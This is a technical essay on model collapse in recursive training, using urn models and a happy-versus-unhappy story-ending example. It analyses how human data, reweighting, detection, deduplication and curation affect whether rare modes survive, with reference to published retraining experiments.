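Most large text corpora draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes a new archive of web pages about once a month. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports 2.10 billion pages, of which 479 million (23%) came from addresses it had never visited before. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages and 0.7 billion new addresses (33%), so most pages in both crawls came from addresses that Common Crawl had already visited.

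Whether a page's address is new doesn't reliably show whether its text is new. Common Crawl finds almost no overlap between monthly archives when it compares exact fingerprints of the pages. But a changed date or advertisement alters a fingerprint, so the articles themselves may not be new.

Developers usually combine many crawls. *Olmo 3* describes a pool of 104 crawls. Exact duplicates made up 67% of the documents, and removing them reduced the total from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another openly documented language model, describes a pool of 99 crawls. Combining crawls is much closer to accumulation than to replacement, because text from early crawls stays in the pool even if it has since disappeared from the web.

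Some corpora keep the repeats as well. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a large public collection whose makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. When they tried keeping only one document per web address, they lost 71.5% of the tokens and models trained on the smaller collection did no better, so they left the repeats in. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media articles taken from FineWeb, keeping only the latest copy from each address cuts the English part from 79 million articles to 21 million. A page that stays online for years can therefore appear in the corpus many times, which gives it extra weight.

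Other developers remove duplicates between crawls and keep the newest copy. This removes an older page only if it closely matches a newer one, so most of the text remains under a later date, although the corpus can look as if it has replaced its old data. In *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024), fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 remained after this step. *K2-V2* also describes preferring newer copies. Keeping only the latest version of each web address is riskier, because if somebody rewrites a page with a language model, the new version replaces the human one.

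If the web pool behaves like an accumulating corpus, a small bias changes it very little. Suppose one mode has a five-point lead in a pool of 104 crawls of equal size, and the next 104 crawls consist entirely of model output sampled at a temperature of 0.95. The lead would grow to about 5.2 points, which would take almost nine years at roughly one crawl a month.

Fine-tuning and preference-tuning data can turn over much faster, because a developer may generate a new set for each model. Gilestro cites documented cases in which more than 98% of this data was synthetic. If each new set came only from the previous model, the replacement column of the table would apply, and the number of generations would depend on how often the developer repeated the process.

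## How much human data prevents lock-in?

So far, we have assumed that people wrote the first corpus and the model wrote everything after it. Marchi and colleagues concluded that such a loop degenerates at any temperature other than 1 unless developers add "a sufficient amount of external data" in each round. They didn't say how much is sufficient, but we can calculate it for two modes.

Suppose people write a fraction h of the new stories in every generation, and a share x_H of their stories end happily. The model writes the rest, of which a share f(x) end happily. The share of happy endings among the new stories is then

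h × x_H + (1 − h) × f(x).

This is the next corpus's share in a replacement loop, and the share that the corpus moves towards in an accumulation loop.

### The threshold for two equal modes

If people write both endings equally often, an even split is still a possible resting point. It attracts the corpus if the slope there is below 1. The human stories don't depend on x, so they add nothing to the slope, and the model's stories contribute 1 − h times the slope of f. Under power feedback, the balance is therefore stable if

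(1 − h)α < 1.

Sampling at temperature T gives α = 1/T, so the condition becomes h > 1 − T. At a temperature of 0.95, people must write more than 5% of the new stories. At 0.8 they must write more than 20%, and at 0.5 more than half.

If the model instead follows the majority of three stories without error, the slope of f is 1.5 and h must exceed one third. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold of one error in six, because adding a fraction h of evenly split human stories changes the new share exactly as if the model wrote the wrong ending with probability h/2.

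d'Amore and Ziccardi (2021), in *Phase Transition of the 3-Majority Dynamics with Uniform Communication Noise*, proved that the one-third threshold also holds in a finite population. In each round of their model, n agents each look at three randomly chosen agents, and all of them adopt the majority opinion at once, as in a replacement loop. With probability p, a coin toss replaces an opinion before the observer sees it. If p is below 1/3, one opinion gains a stable lead within roughly log n rounds and keeps it for a number of rounds that grows as a power of n. If p is above 1/3, any initial majority disappears about as quickly as the lead would have formed. The coin tosses have the same effect as two equal groups of agents who never change their minds and together make up a fraction p of the population.

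The threshold is the same in an accumulation loop if h is the human fraction of the new stories rather than of the whole pile. But the pile approaches equilibrium very slowly. At a temperature of 0.95 with h = 10%, the slope is 0.947, and the pile must grow about 520,000-fold to halve its distance from equilibrium. At this temperature, keeping the old stories does far more to hold the share steady than adding new human ones.

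### When people also favour one ending

Human writing is rarely split evenly. Let d be the corpus's lead, x − 1/2, and d_H the lead in the human stories. While both are small, the corpus settles where

d = h × d_H + (1 − h) × α × d,

which gives

d = d_H × h / (1 − (1 − h)α).

Suppose 55% of human stories end happily, the temperature is 0.95 and people write 10% of each new corpus, twice the threshold. The multiplier is 0.1/0.0526 = 1.9, which would increase the excess over 50% from 5 points to 9.5. Because the exact curve bends slightly, the corpus instead settles at 59.3% happy endings, with 59.8% among the model's own stories. The human data prevent lock-in here but don't restore the human proportion of 55%.

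The table gives the exact resting points for a replacement loop that starts with 55% happy endings, ignoring sampling error.

| Human fraction of each corpus | Happy endings at temperature 0.95 | Happy endings at temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 94% | 99% |
| 5% | 76% | 96% |
| 10% | 59% | 90% |
| 20% | 56% | 74% |
| 50% | 55% | 57% |

When the human data are unequal, their share of the corpus affects how many resting points exist, but there is no sudden jump at the threshold. At a temperature of 0.95 with 2% human data, a corpus that began with mostly unhappy endings would stay about 91% unhappy, even though people prefer happy ones. Above 5% human data, the curve is flatter than the diagonal everywhere, so there is only one resting point and the starting corpus doesn't matter in the long run.

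Staying close to the human proportions takes much more human writing than avoiding lock-in does. To hold happy endings at 56%, one point above the human share, people would have to write about 24% of each corpus if the model samples at a temperature of 0.95, and about 60% if it samples at 0.8.

Rare modes fare worse. Suppose 0.3% of human stories are in verse and the model makes a single choice between verse and prose. With 10% human data at a temperature of 0.95, verse settles at about 0.08% of the corpus, roughly a quarter of its human share. Verse can always come back because people keep writing it, but a corpus of 1,000 stories would often contain none.

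### More than two modes

With more than two equal modes, h > 1 − T still keeps a balanced corpus balanced, but it may not restore balance to one that has already locked in. The curve is steepest at the even split when there are two modes, but with three or more it gets steeper as one mode rises above its equal share, so it can cross the diagonal again at a higher share.

With 100 topics, a temperature of 0.95 and 10% human data spread evenly over the topics, the balance is stable when every topic has 1% of the corpus. But if one topic reaches more than about 5.5% while the others stay equal, it keeps growing until it holds 56%. To undo this, people would have to write more than 13% of each corpus, although 5% would have been enough to prevent it. With ten topics, the locked state persists up to about 7% human data, and with three, up to 5.2%.

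Physicists have found the same pattern in related models of opinion. In *Discontinuous phase transition in an annealed multi-state majority-vote model* (2016), Li, Chen and colleagues simulated agents who usually follow the majority around them. With two opinions, order faded gradually as the noise increased. With three, it vanished in a jump, and over a range of noise levels the outcome depended on whether the population had started ordered or disordered. *Discontinuous phase transitions in the multi-state noisy q-voter model* (2020) reports such jumps in a model where an agent copies q others if they all agree and sometimes picks an opinion at random. The jump occurs for any q above 1 when there are more than two opinions, but only for q above 5 when there are two.

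### One human story per generation

These thresholds look high compared with a result in *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025). *Lost in Retraining* studies a replacement loop in which each generation fits a simple statistical model to M samples from its predecessor. It shows that adding one outside data point per round can prevent collapse, however large M is.

This is because their loop has no bias, so the outside point only has to counter drift. Drift adds a variance of x(1 − x)/M to the share x in each generation, while one human story among M moves the share by about 1/M of its distance from the human share. Both effects are proportional to 1/M, so making the generations larger slows them equally and doesn't change their relative strength.

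For two modes, the formula of Jangjoo and colleagues says that the long-run share of each mode follows a Beta distribution, as the final share does in a plain urn. If m human stories arrive per generation and a fraction q of them end happily, the distribution for the share of happy endings has parameters 2mq and 2m(1 − q). With one human story per generation and q = 1/2, every share is equally likely. The corpus never locks in permanently, but at any given time it is as likely to have 90% happy endings as 50%.

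Adding a few more human stories per generation makes the share vary much less. With q = 0.55, the standard deviation of the share is 29 percentage points with one human story, 11 points with ten and 5 points with 49. These figures are the same with a thousand model stories or a million, although with a million the share takes about 1,000 times as many generations to move across its range.

One human story per generation would help verse little, because a new poem would arrive only about once every 333 generations. With 1,000 model stories per generation, roughly 96% of corpora would contain no verse.

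Jangjoo and colleagues checked their formula by simulating a model of ten magnetic spins for ten million rounds, with 50 model samples and one outside point per round. The simulated distribution matched the predicted one. They also found that a prior, a built-in preference for some parameter values over others, can sometimes replace outside data. But in a model of random counts, the prior they tried did not stop collapse, while one outside point did.

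An unbiased loop needs a fixed number of human stories to prevent lock-in, but a loop with a bias that acts on every sample needs a fixed fraction. At a temperature of 0.95, for example, a small lead grows by a nineteenth in each generation, however many stories the model writes. One human story per million model stories shrinks that lead by only a millionth. To keep an even split stable, the human stories must number more than a nineteenth of the model's, or at least 52,632 for every million.

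### Fluctuation, larger samples and repeated distortion

*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves a more general version of the unbiased result. If each sample has a fixed chance, however small, of coming from an outside source, the model's distribution keeps fluctuating, and its long-run average equals the source's distribution. Borkar calls this "degeneration" to distinguish it from collapse, because the samples are noisier than real data but right on average. If the chance is zero, the distribution shrinks to a single random point.

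A correct average says little about the corpus at any one time. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, calculate the size of the fluctuations for a simple language model that learns the frequency of each next token. If every generation has n samples and a fraction h of them are fresh human data, the expected squared error settles at

R₀ / (1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − h)²),

where R₀ is the error after training once on n human samples.

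If 55% of human stories end happily and 1% of the training data is human, the model's share of happy endings has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with 1,000 stories per generation, but only 0.35 points with a million. If the number of stories per generation keeps growing and the human fraction h stays above some fixed level, the error shrinks to zero. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that the loop can recover the human distribution even if h falls toward zero, for example when h falls like 1/t and the number of stories per generation grows like t², where t is the generation.

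That guarantee holds only if the model copies its corpus without bias. At a temperature of 0.95, h = 1/t drops below the 5% threshold after generation 20, so the corpus locks in no matter how large the samples are. Even a constant h of 10% would leave happy endings at 59.3%.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also consider a detector that discards suspected model output before training. Suppose people write 4% of the new stories, and the detector wrongly rejects 10% of these and accepts half of the model's. The human fraction of what remains is 0.036/(0.036 + 0.48), or 7%, which is enough for a stable balance at a temperature of 0.95. But even an ideal detector has fewer differences to detect as the model's writing becomes more like people's.

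*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analyses a different bias that acts in every round. Developers stop a diffusion model's noise removal slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable, so a little noise stays in every picture. When the next model trains on a mixture of fresh data and these pictures, it reproduces that noise and adds its own.

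When a generative model retrains on a mix of fresh human data and its own outputs, and each round blurs the data, the loop provably converges to a single distribution that differs from the real one, even with perfect learning and unlimited samples. This limit is a mixture of copies of the real data that have been blurred once, twice, three times and so on. If fresh data make up a fraction h of each training set, the copies blurred k times have weight h(1 − h)^(k−1), and the average number of rounds is 1/h. The average is 20 rounds with 5% fresh data and two with 50%.

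More fresh data bring the limit closer to the result of a single round of blurring, but cannot remove that round. As h approaches zero, the limit approaches pure noise. Khelifa and colleagues show that developers can eliminate the accumulated blurring by stopping later in each generation than in the one before, so that the bias shrinks to zero. In the story loop, raising the temperature towards 1 would similarly reduce the bias.

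This damage differs from the lock-in that urns describe. If the real data have two equally common peaks, the blurring pulls both towards the middle until they merge, but neither becomes more common than the other.

### Old human writing and new

A developer who runs short of new human writing can reuse the same human stories in every corpus, because the threshold doesn't depend on whether they are new. If each generation's corpus contains the same 1,000 human stories and at most 9,000 model stories, h stays at 10% or more, and the calculation for a steady supply still applies. The stubborn agents in d'Amore and Ziccardi's model are a fixed stock of this kind.

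However, reusing a stock also preserves its sampling errors. If 57% of the 1,000 stories happen to have happy endings, compared with 55% of the stories people write in general, every generation inherits the extra two points. Topics missing from the stock stay missing, as does anything people start writing about later.

Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, illustrate the difference, although they describe their result as being about fresh data. They consider a shopping or streaming service that retrains its recommender on a log of customers' choices. Customers make some of these choices themselves and leave the rest to the recommender. Han and colleagues measure concentration as the chance that two randomly drawn recommendations are the same, and prove that expected concentration rises in every round.

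Bakshi and Chakraborty refer to "fresh user choices", but their proof reuses one sample of those choices in every round. Their recurrence implies that if the choices were new each round, concentration would fall after the first round of training, because new choices would correct chance imbalances in the first sample.

The rise is also tiny in a large sample. With 1,000 customer choices split 55 to 45 and nine times as many choices by the recommender, concentration starts at 50.5% and levels off at about 50.57%. This proof assumes the recommender copies its log without bias. Elsewhere in the paper, Han and colleagues argue that training can give popular items more exposure than their frequency justifies. That would be majority-favouring selection, a more serious threat to variety.

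Leaving the human stories in a growing pile, instead of adding them to every new corpus, only delays lock-in. After 19 batches of model output, 1,000 human stories still make up 5% of a pile of 20,000, but h is zero because all the new stories come from the model. Marchi and colleagues therefore recommend preserving a copy of the internet from before generative models and reintroducing it into training.

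Even a continuing supply of human data may not prevent lock-in if the model's output keeps growing. Suppose people write 1,000 new stories a year, and the model's yearly output starts at 1,000 but doubles each year. The human fraction of the new stories falls from 50% to 5.9% after four doublings and 3% after five. At a temperature of 0.95, it falls below the threshold between the fourth and fifth doublings.

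### When people write like the model

Human writing may drift towards the model's. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writers who each have a preferred style but partly adopt that of a language model, which may in turn train on what they write. λ measures how far they conform, from 0 for writers who keep their own style to 1 for those who fully adopt the model's.

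We can add this to the story loop. If authors left to themselves would write a share x_P of happy endings, their actual share is (1 − λ)x_P + λf(x). Substituting this for x_H gives a new share of

h(1 − λ) × x_P + (1 − h(1 − λ)) × f(x).

The formula is the same as before, with h(1 − λ) in place of h. Authors who move halfway towards the model therefore count half as much, and the threshold at a temperature of 0.95 rises from 5% to 10%. If they move three-quarters of the way, it rises to 20%.

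In the earlier example, 10% of the data was human, people naturally gave 55% of their stories happy endings, and the corpus settled at 59% happy endings. If writers conform halfway to the corpus, it settles at 76%, and people end 66% of their stories happily. A developer who measured only the gap between human and model writing would underestimate the change, because both have shifted. The arithmetic is the same if writers don't change but half of the supposedly human stories are unlabelled model output.

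Conformity alone doesn't create a bias towards the majority. In the model of Thejaswi and colleagues, which has no such bias, equally conformist authors settle around the average of their own preferred styles when the language model trains on their writing. However, the differences between them shrink to 1 − λ of what they would otherwise be, so half of each difference remains when λ = 0.5.

Personalised models preserve more variety. If each author's model is updated with new text that is two-thirds that author's own writing and one-third everyone's, the same level of conformity preserves three-quarters of each difference between authors. Thejaswi and colleagues illustrated these results with 100 simulated authors and ten abstract features of style. They did not fit the model to real writing, so the actual value of λ remains unknown.

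## Can resampling and selection keep rare modes alive?

A developer who can't get enough new human writing can still choose which of the model's stories go into the next training corpus and how many times each appears. Giving rare kinds of story more than their current share offsets a bias towards the common ones, as long as some rare stories remain.

### Weights that cancel the bias

At a temperature of 0.95, a corpus with 55% happy endings produces a batch with 55.26% happy endings. Suppose the developer gives each story a weight of y^(−β), where y is its mode's share of the batch, and samples the training set from the batch using those weights. With β = 0.05, each unhappy story counts 1.06% more than a happy one, and the share of happy endings returns to 55%.

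Sampling multiplies the log-odds of happy endings by α = 20/19, and the weights multiply them by 1 − β. The whole step therefore follows the power rule with exponent α(1 − β), which is also its slope at an even split. When β = 1 − 1/α, which equals 1 − T, the exponent is 1, so the bias disappears and only drift remains.

Stronger weights over-correct. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 0.947 and the corpus moves toward an even split. In a replacement loop, happy endings would fall from 55% to 52.5% in about 13 generations, even though people prefer them, and verse would rise from 0.3% to about 5%. With β = 1, all modes become equally common in one round. Above β = 1.95, the exponent is below −1, and the majority would alternate between happy and unhappy endings by a growing margin.

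A developer who knows how often people write each kind of story can avoid this by weighting each mode by its human share divided by its share of the batch. That returns happy endings to 55% whatever the model wrote, so the slope is zero. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, train a small network to do something similar by selecting samples that move the next estimate towards one computed from samples labelled as good. They say this works with a constant sample size, but their proof assumes that sampling noise fades to zero, which normally requires the sample size to keep growing, however slowly.

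### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting cannot restore a mode that is missing from the batch. If only one story in a batch of 1,000 is a poem, the developer can bring verse back to 0.3% only by including that poem three times, so the next model learns verse from a single example.

*How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports this limit in Cosmopedia, a synthetic corpus written by the language model Mixtral. When another model scored the texts, human documents had perplexities from 1 to over 100, while nearly all the synthetic ones were below 14. The researchers then selected the synthetic documents whose word patterns best matched human text. Models trained on these did about as well as models trained on unselected synthetic text, because selection could not add the kinds of document that were missing.

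Weights are also unreliable when they are estimated from a small sample. Suppose a batch of a million stories contains 3,000 poems, and the developer estimates the share of poems by labelling 1,000 stories from the batch. About nine in ten such samples would contain between one and six poems. Weights meant to hold the share at 0.3% would then produce anything from 0.15% to 0.9%. One sample in twenty would contain no poems, and in that case the formula would divide by zero.

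The developer must also decide what counts as a mode, and this choice can reverse the correction. If happy and unhappy endings are the two modes, setting β = 1 lowers happy endings from 55% to 50%. If the developer instead splits happy endings into weddings and reunions, the same rule gives each of the three modes a third of the corpus, which raises happy endings to 67%.

### Editing human text

Zhu and colleagues concluded that altering human text slightly was safer than replacing it. Their method uses Meta's language model Llama-3-8B to compute the probability of every token in a human document. If a token's probability is at least 0.99, the method resamples it from the model's eight most likely choices; otherwise, it leaves the token unchanged.

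The method changes very little. A token with a probability of 0.99 has at most a 1% chance of changing when the program redraws it from the model's probabilities. In the biomedical corpus, 27% of tokens had a probability above 0.9, so the program would change fewer than three tokens in a thousand. A story would almost always keep its unhappy ending. The method therefore preserves modes mainly by keeping the human documents, and doesn't favour rare modes.

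Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for linear regression, test error stays below twice its first-round value after any number of editing rounds. This bound can hold only if the total amount of editing is limited. If every round replaced every data point, the error under their formula would grow steadily, as it does in a replacement loop.

In the experiments, further training on edited text instead of the original raised the average score of OLMo-1B, a small open language model, by about two points in biomedicine and finance and 0.3 points in mathematics. The gains from fine-tuning Llama-3-8B were all under half a point. The tests measured question answering and reasoning, so the scores don't show whether any modes survived better.

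### Detecting machine text

Later work has tried to protect human text when nobody knows which documents people wrote. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a detector that estimates the probability q that a document came from a model. They gave each document a sampling weight of (1 − q)^b, with b of at least 1, and drew a training set 1.5 times the size of the original pool, in which no document could appear more than ten times.

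They retrained two small language models for nine generations on pools with equal amounts of human and model text. The final perplexity was 1.5% to 26% lower than when they trained on the whole pool. It was also lower than when they trained on the human text alone, so some of the synthetic text was useful.

Drayson and colleagues' detector, like the one Bakshi and Chakraborty considered, would work against lock-in by raising the human fraction, so it must keep working as models change. It was right about 95% of the time on familiar kinds of text, but only 86% on new subjects and a model it had not seen in training.

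### Ignoring confident predictions

Developers can also change how the model learns. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, skip any training token to which the model already assigns a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. They tested this on two language models, each with about a billion parameters, over six stages as the human share of the data fell from 100% to about a sixth. On a mixture of encyclopaedia text, everyday reasoning and mathematics, one model's final average test score was 55.5 with the method and 52.9 without it, and the other's was 50.8 with it and 50.0 without it. The paper also reports that the method let models tolerate more synthetic data before failing, but gives the factor as 2.3 in the abstract and 1.7 in the conclusion.

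For a single choice between two endings, this rule would have no effect when 55% of endings were happy. Once happy endings passed 90%, the model would learn only from unhappy ones, which would keep the happy share near 90%. Low temperature could still destroy the balance, but one ending would then dominate without reaching fixation.

The same rule would badly over-correct rare modes. If 99.7% of stories are in prose and one token decides between prose and verse, the model would skip that token in every prose story and learn it only from the verse stories. This would push verse towards 10% if the model learned each choice separately. Real networks don't, so the effect should be weaker.

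Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues illustrate over-correction with a bell curve that loses 10% of its variance per generation. Leaving out the middle 10% of the samples raises the variance of the rest by about 11%, which cancels the loss. Leaving out the middle 20% raises it by 24%, so the variance would triple in ten generations. Their simulation was similarly sensitive to the threshold. One threshold delayed collapse considerably, but a slightly lower one could make the variance grow without limit.

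### Removing duplicates

Deduplication, which most developers of web corpora already use, can also protect rare modes, because common outputs are more likely to repeat. Suppose happy and unhappy endings each come in 500 equally likely versions. A batch of 550 happy stories and 450 unhappy ones would contain about 334 different happy stories and 297 different unhappy ones. Removing exact copies would lower the happy share from 55% to about 53%.

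The effect of deduplication depends on how varied each mode is. If happy endings came in 1,000 versions and unhappy ones in 500, the batch would contain about 423 different happy stories, and deduplication would raise the share of happy stories to 59%. Deduplication penalises repetition, which only sometimes indicates that a mode is common. Removing exact copies also has no effect if the model rewords every story slightly.

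### Readers who disagree

Weights based on rarity treat every mode alike. Letting people with different tastes choose the training data can also keep several modes. When everyone shares one fixed preference, their favourites eventually take over. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop that switches at random between two preferences.

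For each training example, the model produces a set of candidates. With probability q, a reader with reward r₁ picks one, and otherwise a reader with reward r₂ does. If the sets are large and the next model learns the choices perfectly, the probability of an output y becomes

new p(y) = old p(y) × [q × e^(r₁(y)) / Z₁ + (1 − q) × e^(r₂(y)) / Z₂],

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of e^(r₁) and e^(r₂) over the old outputs.

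Falahati and colleagues prove that both readers' favourites survive under three conditions. First, the two groups of favourites must not overlap, and both must be present at the start. Second, the share of outputs outside both groups must shrink in every round, which rules out a compromise that both readers quite like. Third, each reader must like the other's favourites much less than their own, by a margin that depends on q. As this margin grows, the corpus approaches a mixture with a share q of the first reader's favourites and 1 − q of the second's. This mixture is also a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to divide a benefit between parties with unequal influence.

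We can solve the two-ending case exactly. Suppose one group of readers weights happy endings c times as heavily as unhappy ones, and the other group does the reverse. The response function is

f(x) = q × cx / (cx + 1 − x) + (1 − q) × x / (x + c(1 − x)).

When both endings survive, the share of happy endings settles at (q(c + 1) − 1)/(c − 1). The table shows the result when readers who prefer happy endings make 55% of the choices.

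| Strength of preference, c | Final share of happy endings | Values of q at which both endings survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 75% | 40% to 60% |
| 2 | 65% | 33% to 67% |
| 4 | 58% | 20% to 80% |
| 10 | 56% | 9% to 91% |

Mild disagreement therefore gives a minority little protection. If c = 1.5 and readers who prefer happy endings make 65% of the choices, unhappy endings disappear. With equal groups, the slope at the even split is 4c/(1 + c)², or 0.96 at c = 1.5. A temperature of 0.95 raises the slope to 1.01, which makes the split unstable. At that temperature, c would have to be at least 1.58 to keep the split stable.

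Falahati and colleagues tested the idea on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. In each of 25 rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and the program kept 2,500, using rewards that each favoured one class. With one reward, the final model produced effectively one class. The effective number of classes was 3.0 with two equally frequent rewards and 5.4 with five.

Unequal rewards did much worse than the ideal limit predicts. When one of two rewards was used for 10%, 20% or 30% of the choices, the effective number of classes was between 1.0 and 1.1, compared with 1.8 for a stable 30–70 split. Weak preferences could explain this, since a group that makes 30% of the choices loses its ending when c is below about 2.3. Imperfect learning could also explain it, and the results don't distinguish between the two.

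In another experiment, they retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Weighting both rewards equally left about 60% of word pairs distinct, compared with 47% to 49% under either reward alone. It also kept both scores competitive, while training on one reward improved that score and worsened the other.

Resampling and selection do not protect a mode that no reader favours. For example, if one group of readers likes happy prose and the other likes unhappy prose, verse still dies out.

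### Publishing what is typical or what meets a standard

Riis studies a different kind of loss, in which text keeps its common words and phrases but loses its longer patterns. A rhyme, for example, can link words ten or more tokens apart, so a model that predicts each token from only the previous two can reproduce it only by chance.

Riis compares two rules for adding text to a public corpus. Under the descriptive rule, programs publish whatever they typically generate. Under the normative rule, they score possible continuations against a standard and favour the better ones. Riis proves that a stable corpus under the descriptive rule contains only patterns the programs can reproduce with their short memory, and that looking further ahead then brings no benefit. Under the normative rule, longer patterns can persist, provided the standard requires them.

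Riis compares the descriptive and normative rules in an exact calculation over 40 generations, using an alphabet of five symbols and programs that remember two symbols and look two further ahead. He measures how far the five-symbol sequences in the corpus differ from those that a two-symbol memory would produce. This gap shrinks almost to zero under the descriptive rule but settles at a positive value under the normative rule. That value is 2.57 bits in the chart's caption but 0.109 in its heading.

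A model can keep longer patterns and still lose modes. In another experiment, Riis retrained a simple model on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction for ten generations, with a filter that rejected continuations likely to lead into unfamiliar word sequences. The model kept more of its original context, but its text became more repetitive. A selection standard protects variety only if it rewards variety or accepts many different kinds of output.

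### Do these methods also protect errors?

Garbled stories are also rare, so a rule based only on rarity will promote them. With β = 0.1, verse at 0.3% of the corpus would grow by about 36% in one generation, while garbled text at 0.1% would grow by 44%.

Drayson and colleagues' results show that this is a practical concern. When they retrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on its own unbiased samples for nine generations, its text became more varied than human writing but also incoherent. Its score for similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7 out of 100. When they sampled at a temperature of 0.9 instead, the text became highly repetitive. Rewarding diversity would help with the repetitive text but make the incoherent text worse.

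Some developers have deliberately selected against rare text. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020) describes a method that first trains a model on all the data, then skips the examples it predicts worst, because training on some of them leads it to make things up. This would also remove good examples of unusual writing.

Checking outputs for correctness can separate useful rare outputs from mistakes. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports experiments in which one model generated solutions to arithmetic tasks and another learned from them. Without checking, the second model did worse than the first even with 10 million examples, 50 times the size of the first model's original training set. Selecting examples with even a mediocre verifier reversed this. The second model overtook the first when selection quality reached about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is random and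 1 is perfect. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) notes that verified synthetic data has sometimes outperformed a full set of human-written data.

These gains may not last through many rounds. *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that models trained on the same amount of reward-filtered data each round improved at first and then got worse. Models improved more steadily when the amount increased each round, although performance still fell in some very long runs.

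A verifier can also eliminate a rare mode if it wrongly rejects good examples of that mode more often than others. Suppose it accepts 90% of good prose stories but only 80% of good poems, perhaps because it was trained on few poems. In a replacement loop, poems would lose about 11% of their share per generation and about half of it in six generations. A developer could correct this by reweighting the outputs that pass, but only while some poems still do.

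## How closely do real retraining chains follow the urn?

Retraining real models can test three predictions of the urn model. Keeping old data should slow or stop the loss of modes. If some step in the loop favours the majority, the leading mode should gain share. If the modes start with equal shares, early chance should determine which one leads, so repeated runs should end with different leading modes.

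Experiments support the prediction about old data, though most measured something other than mode shares. The leading mode grew in some retraining loops but not in others. Few experiments address whether chance determines which mode comes to dominate, and those that do suggest that the network's existing biases often determine this.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued that the reported collapses came from discarding all earlier data at each generation, and that a loop that kept its data would stay stable. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), using three settings where Shumailov and colleagues had demonstrated collapse.

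The simplest setting was a bell curve refitted 100 times, with between 10 and 1,000 new points per generation. Under replacement, the variance shrank towards zero and the centre drifted away. Under accumulation, both levelled off. Kazdan and colleagues proved that under accumulation, the expected variance of a one-dimensional curve with n points per generation settles at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) times its original value. That is 98% for n = 100, which agrees with Ott's calculation, and 84% for n = 10.

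They also fine-tuned three versions of Gemma 2, Google's open language model, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The real data were about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, a collection of instructions and answers. Over ten generations, the error on real text rose when each model trained only on its predecessor's answers, but stayed fairly level when the answers accumulated alongside the real data.

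Kazdan and colleagues also tested a third kind of loop, in which they kept all the data but trained each model on a random sample of fixed size. Error rose faster than under full accumulation and more slowly than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. They found this in five settings, including small language models trained from scratch on children's stories. Seddik and colleagues' toy language model behaved much the same way.

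Kernel density estimation, the remaining setting, was an exception because, with the simplest options, error could keep growing very slowly even under accumulation. This method places a small smooth bump on every data point, so each generation blurs the data slightly. The slow growth fits the earlier calculation for temperature, in which old data limited drift permanently but only delayed a bias. Choosing the width of the bumps more carefully removed the problem.

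None of these tests counted modes. A bell curve has only one, and Kazdan and colleagues didn't sort Gemma's answers into kinds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list "modal collapse" separately from the growth in test error that they studied. The results support the urn's account of sampling error, but a model could pass all of these tests while one kind of answer slowly replaced the others.

Kazdan and colleagues also tested whether the number of real examples matters more than their proportion. In the urn calculations, a fixed number of real examples is enough to counter drift, but countering a bias takes a fixed proportion. In a single round of fine-tuning, both affected the error. Taken alone, the number of real examples explained 59% of the variation in error, and the proportion explained 34%. Adding some synthetic examples helped when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer. With more, synthetic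 data almost always made results worse, and purely real datasets beat mixed ones that contained ten times as much real data. But one round can't show which quantity prevents lock-in, because lock-in depends on what happens when the bias repeats.

### Does the leading mode grow?

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the share of outputs with each political leaning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American political news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a new version of every article, and the next generation trained on those versions, for ten generations. A separate classifier, trained on other articles from the same collection, labelled the political leaning of each output.

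After GPT-2 was trained on the balanced human articles, 53.7% of the articles it wrote were already right-leaning. That share rose to 67.6% by the sixth generation and then levelled off. Centre-leaning articles stayed at about 35%, so left-leaning ones had almost disappeared.

The three modes had equal shares of the corpus, so the lead came from GPT-2, which wrote 47% right-leaning, 48% centre-leaning and only 5% left-leaning articles before any fine-tuning. That bias can't account for the whole rise, because the right-leaning share ended 20 points above its original level. The program always picked the most probable next token, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero and favours the majority as strongly as sampling can. Plausibly, GPT-2's bias created the lead and the decoding enlarged it.

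The lead may have stopped growing because human text kept entering the loop. The program prompted GPT-2 with a 64-token passage from an original article, had it write the next 64 tokens, and then moved on to the next original passage. So even the replacement loop received balanced human prompts in every generation.

Keeping old data helped here too. The right-leaning share in the tenth generation was 42.7% when Wang and colleagues accumulated all the data and 41.9% when they kept a random tenth of the real articles in each round.

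They then started again with centre-leaning articles only. The share of centre-leaning articles rose from 72.9% in the first model's output to 88.2% by the tenth generation. Keeping a tenth of the real articles preserved the quality of the text but could hardly have prevented this rise, and did not, since all the real articles belonged to the leading mode.

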